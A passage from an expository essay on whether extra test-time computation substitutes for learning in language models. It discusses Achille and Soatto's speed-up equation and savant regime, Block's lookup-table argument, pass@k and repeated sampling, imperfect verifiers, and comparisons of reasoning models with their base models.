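| 10²⁰ | 0.8 bits | 1.7 |

Achille and Soatto call 100,000 tokens realistic for fine-tuning a model to reason, but a clear underestimate for training one from scratch. One reason they give is that a model has to see a fact several times before it can tell that the fact is useful. With the correct exponent, the formula's estimate is far more data than any developer has. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Hilberg's law gives only a proportionality, and the value of β comes from ordinary text, not from chains of thought. Achille and Soatto say that their result strongly justifies the power laws seen in reasoning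 models, but this also depends on Hilberg's law holding for chains of thought. The mistake in the exponent does not affect the speed-up equation or the K(q) limit, since neither contains β.

The facts also take up memory. If β is 0.8, ten trillion tokens contain about 25 billion different facts. Storing them at one bit each takes about three gigabytes, again leaving out constants. Achille and Soatto add that a model needs more memory by some constant factor if it learns as it reads, because it must also keep facts that have not yet proved useful.

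### Recall counts as much as insight

The equation holds regardless of how D made the solution more probable. If D contains the solution and the model has memorised it, ν(h|D) is close to 1 and ℓ(h|D) is close to 0, so I_ν(h:D) reaches its maximum, ℓ(h). Proper time falls to T(h), the time needed to write the solution down. Achille and Soatto derive this result for a prompt that contains a complete plan. Similarly, if a task requires a random 40-bit password, memorising it from the training data makes the search 2⁴⁰ times shorter without teaching the model any method.

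Suppose one model has memorised most of a worked solution and another has learned a useful theorem, and each now gives the solution a probability of 2⁻¹² instead of 2⁻⁴⁰. Both have gained 28 bits. On the next problem of the same type, the theorem may save another 28 bits, while the memorised solution saves none. So we can't tell recall from insight using one value of I(h:D), but we can using an average over many new problems, as long as their solutions are absent from D.

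Epiplexity doesn't separate recall from insight either. A random key that occurs once in the data adds nothing to epiplexity, because storing the key takes as many bits as it saves. If the key occurs a thousand times, the best program stores it, so it counts as structure.

### Block's table of conversations

Philosophers have long debated an extreme case of recall. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against defining intelligence by behaviour alone. He criticised a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

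Block imagined a machine that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which its own side sounds sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. Block said the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it seems to have belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He didn't require the processing to resemble a human's, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours.

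The table holds complete information about every reply, so the machine has nothing left to search for. If Block is right, a very short search does not by itself make a machine intelligent.

But the table would be impossibly large. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows the judge up to 500 characters per message. With a 30-character alphabet, there are already about 10⁷³⁹ possible opening messages of that length. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) generously allows 10²⁰ bits for a whole conversation. He points out that the table would still be finite, but far too big to fit in the observed universe.

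Aaronson describes how other writers used this point against John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument also involves a program that passes the test without understanding anything. They replied that we can learn nothing about programs that could exist from a fictional giant table. To explain how a compact, efficient program could pass, they said, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but declines to say whether efficiency determines if a program has a mind. He argues that anyone who claims machines can't pass the test has to appeal to limits on computing resources, because a finite table would pass. He also mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find.

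The argument from size works only if the possible questions far outnumber the answers the solver could store. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds two terabytes, which is too little to store a reply to each of 10⁷³⁹ opening messages. If it replies sensibly to arbitrary ones, it must be using a more general method. But the answers to a test of 1,000 problems, at 100 bits each, fit in 12.5 kilobytes, so the argument can't rule out that the model recalled them.

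McDermott doubts that even the full table would be unintelligent. In principle, someone could automatically compute an intelligent program's response to every possible input in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of that program, and McDermott argues that it would be just as intelligent, though with a shorter lifespan. A language model's memorised solution may likewise come from reasoning that a person or the model itself did earlier. Proper time counts only the work done after the problem arrives, so it doesn't measure that earlier reasoning.

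### Memorising what can be reused

When a verifier is available, Achille and Soatto want a model to keep as much information from its data as it can store and retrieve. In ordinary machine learning, a model that memorises too many details of its training examples tends to do worse on new ones. With a verifier, a wrong guess only wastes time, and a detail that was irrelevant in training may help later.

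Achille and Soatto mainly mean reusable procedures. If mathematicians often repeat the same sequence of steps, they turn it into a named theorem, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and are then more likely to think of it. If the steps take 60 bits to specify and the name takes 8, each use of the name saves 52 bits, which makes the search about 4.5 quadrillion times shorter. In the journal version, they describe such shortcuts as structured compressions of procedures, as opposed to rote patterns. They also accept shortcuts that are only roughly true. An animal may survive better by remembering how fast feathers fall than by working it out from physics, although the remembered speed would be wrong in a vacuum.

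The equation counts a bit saved by a theorem the same as a bit saved by a copied answer, so it doesn't distinguish reusable procedures from rote patterns. They differ in how much they save relative to the memory they use. Storing the theorem and its name takes 68 bits, and using it once in each of 1,000 new problems saves 52,000 bits. A copied 60-bit solution takes nearly as much memory and saves 60 bits each time the same problem recurs, but nothing on other problems. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek similarly proposed adding a reasonable limit on program size to the Turing test, so that a program can pass only by compressing what it knows about the world.

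## The argument that free computing time removes the need to learn

If training only shortens the search of a solver that has a verifier, then a solver with unlimited time to search does not need training. Achille and Soatto accept this conclusion and infer that developers who want a model to learn must penalize it for the time it uses. Their argument has five steps.

1. Every problem has a perfect verifier, which accepts correct answers and nothing else.
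2. Computing time is free, so the solver's reward depends on whether it reaches an accepted answer and not on when.
3. Universal search eventually reaches an accepted answer to any problem that has one, so it earns the full reward.
4. Universal search uses no training data. A solver can therefore earn the full reward without learning anything from data.
5. If time has a price, a faster solver earns more. Since log speed-up = I(h:D), a solver that wants to be faster has to take in information from its data.

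The first two steps are assumptions, and the third is Levin's theorem. The fourth follows from them, and the fifth depends on the speed-up equation.

Even the solver in step 4 has to learn to act as a general-purpose computer. Achille and Soatto prove that any solver for a wide enough range of tasks must be able to do this. For any program M, someone could set the task "find the output of M on this input", with a verifier that accepts only that output. A solver that succeeds at every task of this kind can run every program, including universal search, so it has nothing more to learn.

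Their example is chess. A search through all possible moves would eventually find the best one, so training can only make the choice faster, not better. But with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ahead ten moves by each side means following about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines of play, which would take about 180 trillion years at Stockfish's 60 million positions a second. Hutter, who also used chess to illustrate a universal method, remarked that a brute-force player limited to a reasonable time plays very poorly.

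### The savant curve

Real solvers have neither unlimited time nor none, so it helps to know how much a solver has to learn for a given time budget. Suppose a problem has proper time τ before training, and training supplies I bits about the solution. Proper time then falls to τ/2^I. To solve the problem within T steps, the solver needs

τ/2^I ≤ T.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

I ≥ log τ − log T.

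Every doubling of the budget therefore reduces the amount the solver has to learn by one bit.

Achille and Soatto print this last inequality the wrong way round, with ≤, in both the preprint and the journal version. As printed, it would set a maximum on what the solver learns, and a solver that had learned nothing would always satisfy it. Their text and figure caption make the intended meaning clear. The caption gives the information needed as log(L/T), where L is the time the task initially takes.

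Memory sets a second limit, because a model can't use more information about a solution than its weights can hold. Achille and Soatto assume that developers enlarge a model as they give it more time, but they don't specify how quickly its capacity grows. The table uses a problem with log τ = 40 and assumes, for illustration, that the weights can hold one useful bit for each doubling of the budget.

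| Budget in steps | Time at 100 steps a second | Bits required | Bits the weights can hold | Solved within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 10 seconds | 30 | 10 | no |
| 2²⁰ | 3 hours | 20 | 20 | yes |
| 2³⁰ | 4 months | 10 | 30 | yes |
| 2⁴⁰ | 350 years | 0 | 40 | yes |

With the smallest budget, the model fails even if it fills its memory with useful information. At 2²⁰ steps, it has just enough memory for the 20 bits it needs. From there on, it solves the problem every time but needs less and less information, and at 2⁴⁰ steps it needs none. Achille and Soatto call this the savant regime. In their figure, the information a model holds rises to a peak and then falls to zero, while its reward rises to the maximum and stays there. The reward alone therefore doesn't distinguish a model at the peak from one at 2⁴⁰ steps that has learned nothing.

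This is why they consider plots of accuracy against model size a misleading guide to progress. They would rather measure the rate of success per unit of time or computation.

The curve describes a single problem, but a real test contains problems of very different difficulty. With a budget of 2⁴⁰ steps, a solver needs no information for the problem in the table but still needs 60 bits for one with log τ = 100. What counts as a large budget also depends on the use. Soatto, in *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, a post on Amazon's science site, says that there is no unique scale at which language models enter the savant regime. An answer may be worth waiting centuries for in scientific discovery, but only milliseconds in algorithmic trading.

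### Putting a price on time

To keep a model out of the savant regime, Achille and Soatto propose training it on the reward

R − λ log τ,

where R is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, τ is the proper time after training, and λ is the price of time. Because the penalty uses a logarithm, halving the proper time is worth the same amount, λ, whether the search takes a trillion steps or a thousand.

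They then write the same reward as R + λI, which suggests that charging for time amounts to paying for information. The two expressions aren't quite equal. The speed-up equation says that log τ after training is log τ before training minus I, so

R − λ log τ(h|D) = R + λI − λ log τ(h).

Training can't change the last term, which depends on the model before training. Suppose λ is 0.01 and log τ starts at 40. A correct answer earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 before training. If training supplies 20 bits, the same answer earns 0.80. The shorter expression, R + λI, gives 1.00 and 1.20. Both figures are too high by 0.40, but the gain from training is still 0.20, so the two expressions rank models in the same order.

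That holds only while the model keeps to the same path, since neither R + λI nor the speed-up equation accounts for the gain from finding a shorter one.

A penalty on computing time encourages learning only if the training data help with new problems. Otherwise, it just lowers the score. Achille and Soatto expect the penalty to improve the quality of what a model learns as well as reduce its running costs, but memorised answers are rewarded too.

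They also describe a possible drawback. Under time pressure, a model may start to answer a common type of problem at once instead of working through it step by step, as people do with practised skills. This saves time and energy in a stable environment, but if the environment changes, the habit may no longer fit, and the model has to be able to work the answer out again.

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of right and wrong ones. For these, Achille and Soatto use a simpler price. If R* is the best reward found so far, c the cost of each token and T the total number of tokens, the user's net gain is

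J = R* − cT.

The solver now has to decide when to stop. They adopt a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979 for a person choosing which of several closed boxes to open, when each costs something to open and contains an unknown prize. Each possible next attempt gets an index z, defined by

E[max(R − z, 0)] = cost of the attempt.

The solver makes the attempt with the highest index, and stops when its best answer so far is worth at least as much as every remaining index. For example, suppose an attempt costs 0.05 and has a 10% chance of producing an answer worth 1, and otherwise produces nothing of value. Its index z satisfies 0.1 × (1 − z) = 0.05, so z = 0.5. The solver should make the attempt if its best answer so far is worth 0.4, and stop if that answer is worth 0.6.

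If computing time becomes free, z rises to 1 and the solver continues until it has an answer worth 1, so the result is again exhaustive search. When computing time isn't free, the solver has to know the chance of success in advance, and Achille and Soatto say it has to learn to forecast this. The rule is also optimal only if the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts by one language model often aren't, since a misunderstanding that spoils one may well spoil the next. Achille and Soatto say the rule is still generally strong in such cases.

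### When the verifier makes mistakes

Achille and Soatto limit their theorems to problems with a perfect verifier, but they believe the trade-offs they describe extend further. That belief is doubtful for step 4, because if the verifier is even slightly unreliable, learning makes accepted answers more likely to be right, a benefit that has nothing to do with speed. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one in a million wrong ones. A blind solver that proposes a correct answer once in a billion tries will, in a billion tries, produce about one correct answer and about 1,000 wrong ones that the verifier accepts, so an accepted answer has only about a 0.1% chance of being right. A trained solver that proposes a correct answer once in a thousand tries will, in a million tries, produce about 1,000 correct answers and about one wrong one that the verifier accepts, so an accepted answer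 has about a 99.9% chance of being right.

More computing time doesn't help the blind solver, because it is just as quick to find wrong answers that the checker accepts. The solver could improve only with a better checker or better guesses. In this case learning affects accuracy, contrary to the assumption in step 4 that search alone can guarantee it.

The argument also requires the search to leave the world unchanged. An anonymous reviewer of Achille and Soatto objected to their use of the word "agent", which traditionally refers to a system whose every action changes the world, and said that a system that only computes should be called a "reasoner". Achille and Soatto replied that modern agents do act when they retrieve data, execute code or run a verifier, and that such actions can leave the world unchanged and so fit into a search. This justifies the word, but the argument still doesn't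 cover actions that can't be undone.

### Needing less and learning less

Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that a solver does not *need* to learn. A solver that has learned a great deal also gets the full reward. If nothing in the reward distinguishes it from a solver that hasn't, training could produce either one.

Achille and Soatto go further. They say a solver learns to be faster if and only if it learns from data, and that this "suggests" it can learn from data if and only if its training rewards speed. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A model may pick up information while training for some other purpose and become faster as a side effect. Similarly, the falling part of the savant curve shows the least information a model needs. In the table, a model with 2³⁰ steps needs 10 bits and has room for 30, and the inequality doesn't require it to discard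 the other 20.

Something else would have to break the tie, such as a penalty on information in the weights, which Achille and Soatto describe as the classical way to make a model generalise. They write it as R − αI(w:D), where w stands for the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. If computing time carries no penalty and α is even slightly above zero, the best solver is the savant, because it earns the full reward and stores the least. A penalty on time favours storing more information. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two penalties is stronger, and training methods may include some form of both.

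Training also has to find the savant. In reinforcement learning, a model that starts with no useful knowledge gets no reward until an attempt succeeds. For the problem in the table, one such attempt would take about 350 years at 100 tokens a second. A model is also unlikely to discover universal search by chance. The small transformers that Brösamle and Eckstein trained on Sudokus learned a search procedure from step-by-step demonstrations of it. Reasoning models start from a base model that already knows a great deal, so they can usually get a higher reward more easily by making better use of that knowledge.

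Developers don't offer free computing time anyway. They normally limit the length of each attempt during training, which has much the same effect as penalizing the use of time. If a model gets one attempt of at most T tokens, its average reward is its probability of succeeding within T tokens, which it can raise only by making paths that succeed within that limit more likely. If a single path accounts for the successes, going from one success in 4,096 attempts to one in four raises that path's log probability by ten bits, even though the reward has no explicit term for time.

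### Pretraining without a time penalty

Before any reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The model learns a great deal this way, although the training objective has no term for time. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that only time-bound systems learn.

Soatto answers that pretraining implicitly limits time. The model has to predict each token in a single forward pass (one trip through its layers), so it has no opportunity to search. He writes that pretraining sets "the cost of time" to a minimum value, but his reply works only if he means that the time allowed is at its minimum, which puts the cost of extra time at its maximum. He adds that the worked solutions developers use to teach step-by-step reasoning are expensive to write, so they tend to be short, and a model trained on them learns how the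 annotators valued time.

The single forward pass explains why the model has to store what it learns in a form it can use at once. But pretraining also differs from the setting of the argument because the model has no verifier to check its predictions as it makes them. With unlimited time to predict the end of a sentence about a stranger's birthplace, it could list every town in the world, but it would still need data to choose among them.

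Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, published in 1964, assumes unlimited time and memory, yet its predictions depend entirely on the data it has seen. It runs all possible programs, keeps those that reproduce that data and averages their predictions. The review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes large pretrained models as approximations to this ideal, though it says the gap is still large. It calls them "amortized" predictors because they do much of the computation during training and can then predict quickly.

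Achille and Soatto answer this too, but their answer depends on what "learning" means. They don't count Solomonoff's method as learning in the classical sense, because a system that uses it has to repeat all its work if the same task comes up again. A predictor with unlimited time could keep its data as raw text and analyse all of it afresh for every question. On this view, a shortage of time forces a system to process its data in advance. That claim is reasonable but weaker than "free computing time removes the need to learn", because the predictor still needs the data.

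### How far real budgets are from the savant regime

The savant regime is also far out of reach for most problems. Suppose an answer is only ten tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible answers. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to test them all, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Even if a billion different answers were correct, the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

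Picking one string out of 10⁵⁰ takes about 166 bits of information. A chain of 100,000 tokens that spends 50 tokens on each candidate can try 2,000 candidates, which accounts for 11 of those bits. A thousand such chains can try two million, which accounts for 21. The other 145 bits have to come from how the model interprets the question, using what it learned in training. If developers doubled the budget every year, blind search would take another 145 years to cover all the strings. So blind enumeration can't explain the gains that today's models get from test-time compute on problems like these. Soatto agrees that universal search is "not viable in practice", and he and Achille present the savant regime as a limit that scaling might approach.

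Some problems can be solved by trying every possible answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a solver with a perfect verifier and 1,000 attempts per problem would get full marks without knowing any mathematics. The same is true of a puzzle with a few million possible settings if the model can write a program that tries them all. On tests like these, a high score is weak evidence of learning unless the number of attempts is small or the model has to choose its answer without a verifier.

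Soatto's post opens with a much broader claim, that AI models become less insightful as they grow larger. In the paper, Achille and Soatto more cautiously call brute-forcing a "possible failure mode" in the limit of unbounded model size and computing. Their curve is a simplified illustration of what they expect, not a plot of measurements from real models. It also depends on their assumption that time budgets grow along with models. If a developer makes a model larger but keeps the time budget the same, the model needs the same amount of information and has more room for it. A larger number of parameters alone is therefore no reason to expect less insight.

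Soatto makes a testable prediction that, at some point, training a model with a penalty on time will improve its absolute performance on new tasks as well as make it cheaper to run. If models are past the peak of the savant curve, the penalty should make them learn more that is useful for other tasks. If they are well short of the peak, they already have to learn as much as they can hold, and the penalty may mainly cut off chains of thought that they need.

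The calculation with 10⁵⁰ candidates rules out blind search but not extensive guided search. A model that gives each of the ten correct tokens a probability of one in four will find the whole answer only about once in a million attempts, even though training and the question have supplied 146 of the 166 bits needed to identify it.

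## What repeated sampling achieves without new methods

If a model finds the right answer once in a million attempts, giving it more attempts makes it more likely to succeed, even without a better method. Researchers measure this effect by asking an unchanged model each question many times and counting the questions for which at least one answer is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Large Language Monkeys*, whose title alludes to the monkeys at typewriters that Hutter also mentions.

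The experiments used five sets of problems: school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs, programming contests (CodeContests) and bugs in real software (SWE-bench Lite). Models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets and 250 at each software bug. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt and settings, and the model never saw its other attempts or their test results.

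The share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts increased from one to 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where a solution is an edit that makes the software pass its tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same software tools, solved 26.7% for $51.

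### Calculating pass@k

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3%, the model has about a 53% chance of solving the problem within 250 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,000. The model doesn't improve between attempts, so its last attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first.

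In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw N samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k),

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k samples out of N. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain only wrong answers. For example, with 10 samples, 2 of them correct, there are 252 ways to pick five, and 56 of these contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting 2/10 into the first formula would give 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average. Brown and colleagues took the unbiased formula from work on code models that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021, and averaged the result over all problems.

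If none of the N samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every k, whether the problem is impossible for the model or very hard.

### Why the curve is a power law

The formula for a single problem predicts that failures disappear exponentially, but the average over many problems falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it often follows a power law,

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^−b,

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once the model has solved most of the problems, the left side is close to the share still unsolved.

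Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attributed the difference to how p varies across problems. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had p = 0.5, only 0.2% would remain after 9 attempts, and practically none after 99. When p varies, the model soon solves the easy problems, and nearly all the problems left after 99 attempts have a p below 5%.

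More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). A small b means the set contains many very hard problems. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved problems. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for 128 MATH problems and found that each problem's curve was exponential while the average followed a power law.

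The smooth curve reflects how difficult the problems are for the model, so it is not evidence that the model reasons better as it makes more attempts. A set without very hard problems would not produce a power law.

The spread also makes average success rates misleading. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of MATH problems per attempt on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates from the measured rates that ten attempts solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

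Researchers can use the spread of p to forecast results for more attempts than they have run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fitting a curve to the distribution of p and using it to calculate pass@k for large k. The forecast depends most on the problems with the smallest p, for which a limited sample provides the least information.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. The first doubling of the number of runs added 5.4 percentage points and the last added only 1.5, so Epoch AI estimated that the share solved would level off below 50%. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed.

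These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would find this solution once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of finding it. If all ten problems were like this, there would still be a 38% chance that all 1,000 extra attempts failed.

### How much the model has to know

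In Brown and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose a great deal with repeated sampling, although the model learned nothing. But this is guided search, because every attempt comes from a distribution that training shaped. If training had raised the probability of a single solution path from 0.3% to 53%, it would have supplied about 7.5 bits of information about the solution. Getting the same gain from 250 attempts therefore replaces only that much information. Even 10,000 attempts replace at most about 13 bits, a small part of the roughly 166 bits needed to pick one string out of 10⁵⁰.

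Repeated sampling can fail when the model doesn't guide it toward correct answers. None of the eight Pythia models, a family of small language models, solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

On MATH, one of the smallest Pythia models, with 160 million parameters, rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of these successes may be luck, because 10,000 blind guesses can also succeed when the answer is a small whole number. Brown and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chains of thought that ended in answers marked correct on GSM8K, and judged 96 of them sound. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, and three of the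 other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. This is good evidence that Llama's rare successes were mostly real solutions, but it is little help in judging a much weaker model on harder problems. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain Epoch AI's result, because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

Extra knowledge can also help more than extra attempts. Brown and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model always solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion-parameter model because it could make more attempts, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. In Epoch AI's collection of runs, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. ChatGPT Agent was the only system that could search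 the web, which Epoch AI thinks explains the difference.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

A correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if someone can identify it. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to choose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote can't pick a correct answer that the model gives once in 100 attempts if it gives some wrong answer more often.

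Unit tests miss some mistakes in programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs, kept those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. One faulty program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

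Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. It then accepts an attempt with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the accepted answers from N attempts, the probability of ending up with a correct one is

(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. For example, suppose p is 5% and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones.

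| Attempts | At least one answer is correct | The chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 51% |

After 100 attempts, the candidates almost certainly include a correct answer, but the user has only about an even chance of picking one, and further attempts don't improve that chance.

Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling is lower for weaker models, since more of their accepted programs are wrong. Some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Iyengar, however, found that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, probably because these are more often nearly right. The two findings are compatible because weak models write more wrong programs. For example, if a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its wrong programs, 31%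 of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is wrong 20% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong programs, 2% of its accepted programs are wrong.

More attempts can even do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and tried various penalties for wrong programs that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. The model solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. This happened much faster with some models than others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

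Asking several models to judge each answer is only a partial remedy, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Verifiers also reject correct answers. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

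Proof checkers avoid most of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. AI systems must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, so they can't make up for poor guidance with unlimited attempts.

### Many attempts or one long chain

Independent attempts make no use of earlier failures. A thief who guesses at random has a 63% chance of opening a three-digit lock in 1,000 tries, while one who remembers which numbers have failed is certain to open it. A model writing a long chain of thought can also see what it has already tried, and may notice a mistake and go back. But it may keep returning to the same wrong idea, as happened in the experiments with revised answers.

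Comparisons of independent sampling and revision disagree, partly because they control for different things. Gu and colleagues found that their models did better with independent answers than with revision. They compared equal numbers of answers, although the models wrote shorter chains of thought when revising.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave both approaches the same token allowance and got the opposite result. Successive revisions won in 43 of 45 combinations of model, benchmark and number of attempts. In the most extreme case, a Qwen3 model with six attempts per problem solved 76.7% of 30 competition problems by revising and 30% by voting over independent answers. But each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. This limit may account for part of the gap, because a model that ran out of tokens could continue from its earlier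 work in the next revision, while an independent attempt had to start again.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also compared methods at equal token budgets, but there independent chains did better. With 16,000 tokens shared between them, they were about 22% and 47% more accurate than two methods of prolonging a single chain. Prolonging a chain sometimes made the answers worse. This is evidence against making a model continue just to lengthen its chain, but some problems do need a long chain.

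*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a task that requires a model to carry out many steps in order without a mistake. A Gemma 3 model answered each turn either with a chain of thought or by voting over short answers that together used as many tokens. Voting helped slightly, but the chain of thought did far better.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen. Its task gives a model a list of connections between points and asks which of two end points can be reached from a starting point. In the simplest version, the points lie on two separate paths of the same length, and their labels are random. The paper assumes that the model can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time in its chain. If the chain stops before it has followed about half the path, the model has no information about where the path leads and must guess, and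 a vote over even a million such guesses has only a one-in-two chance of being right.

In a harder version, each junction on the route offers a short way and a long way to the next. A brief chain can finish only if it takes the short way nearly every time. Even with a one-in-two chance at each of 20 junctions, it would take the short way at all of them only about once in a million attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that the number of brief chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions, whereas one chain about a third longer almost always succeeds. They saw a similar pattern in experiments with small transformers and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, where a slightly shorter chain needed many more attempts to compensate.

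Although the proof concerns an artificial task and a simplified picture of how a chain works, it shows that long chains can do things that repeated short ones can't with any reasonable amount of compute. Experiments with repeated sampling therefore can't settle what happens inside a long chain. Rance and colleagues describe independent sampling as search with a fixed model, and successive revision as a kind of learning in which the model builds on its own ideas. The model's weights don't change in either case, but during revision the text it has already written can change what it tries next.

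Brown and colleagues' software experiment contains both processes. Each of the 250 attempts was a whole session in which the model looked through and edited the code, and could use what it found at one step to decide on the next. The rise from 15.9% to 56% measures only the gain from starting new sessions, not how much of the success within each session came from a learned method and how much from trial and error.

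## Reasoning models compared with their base models

Researchers can also use repeated sampling to measure what training adds. Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a base model attempts many problems and receives a reward whenever a verifier accepts its answer. If the trained model solves problems that the base model still fails after many samples, training has added something that more sampling would not have supplied. Otherwise, it has only made existing solutions more likely.

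RLVR might well add nothing new, since it can reward only answers that the model already produces. In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage,

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group).

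If one of eight answers is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no direct effect on the model.

AlphaZero also learned only from its own games, yet it became far stronger. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that language models may differ because there are far more possible texts than possible moves in a board game, so a model depends on its earlier training to find any correct answer. They add that the same training makes the model unlikely to try an unusual approach that works.

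### The curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RLVR versions that other researchers had released. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested these on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one on mathematics with images. In those three pairs, the starting model already had some fine-tuning, because RLVR is often unstable without it.

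Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and let them write up to 16,384 tokens. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.6 for both. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

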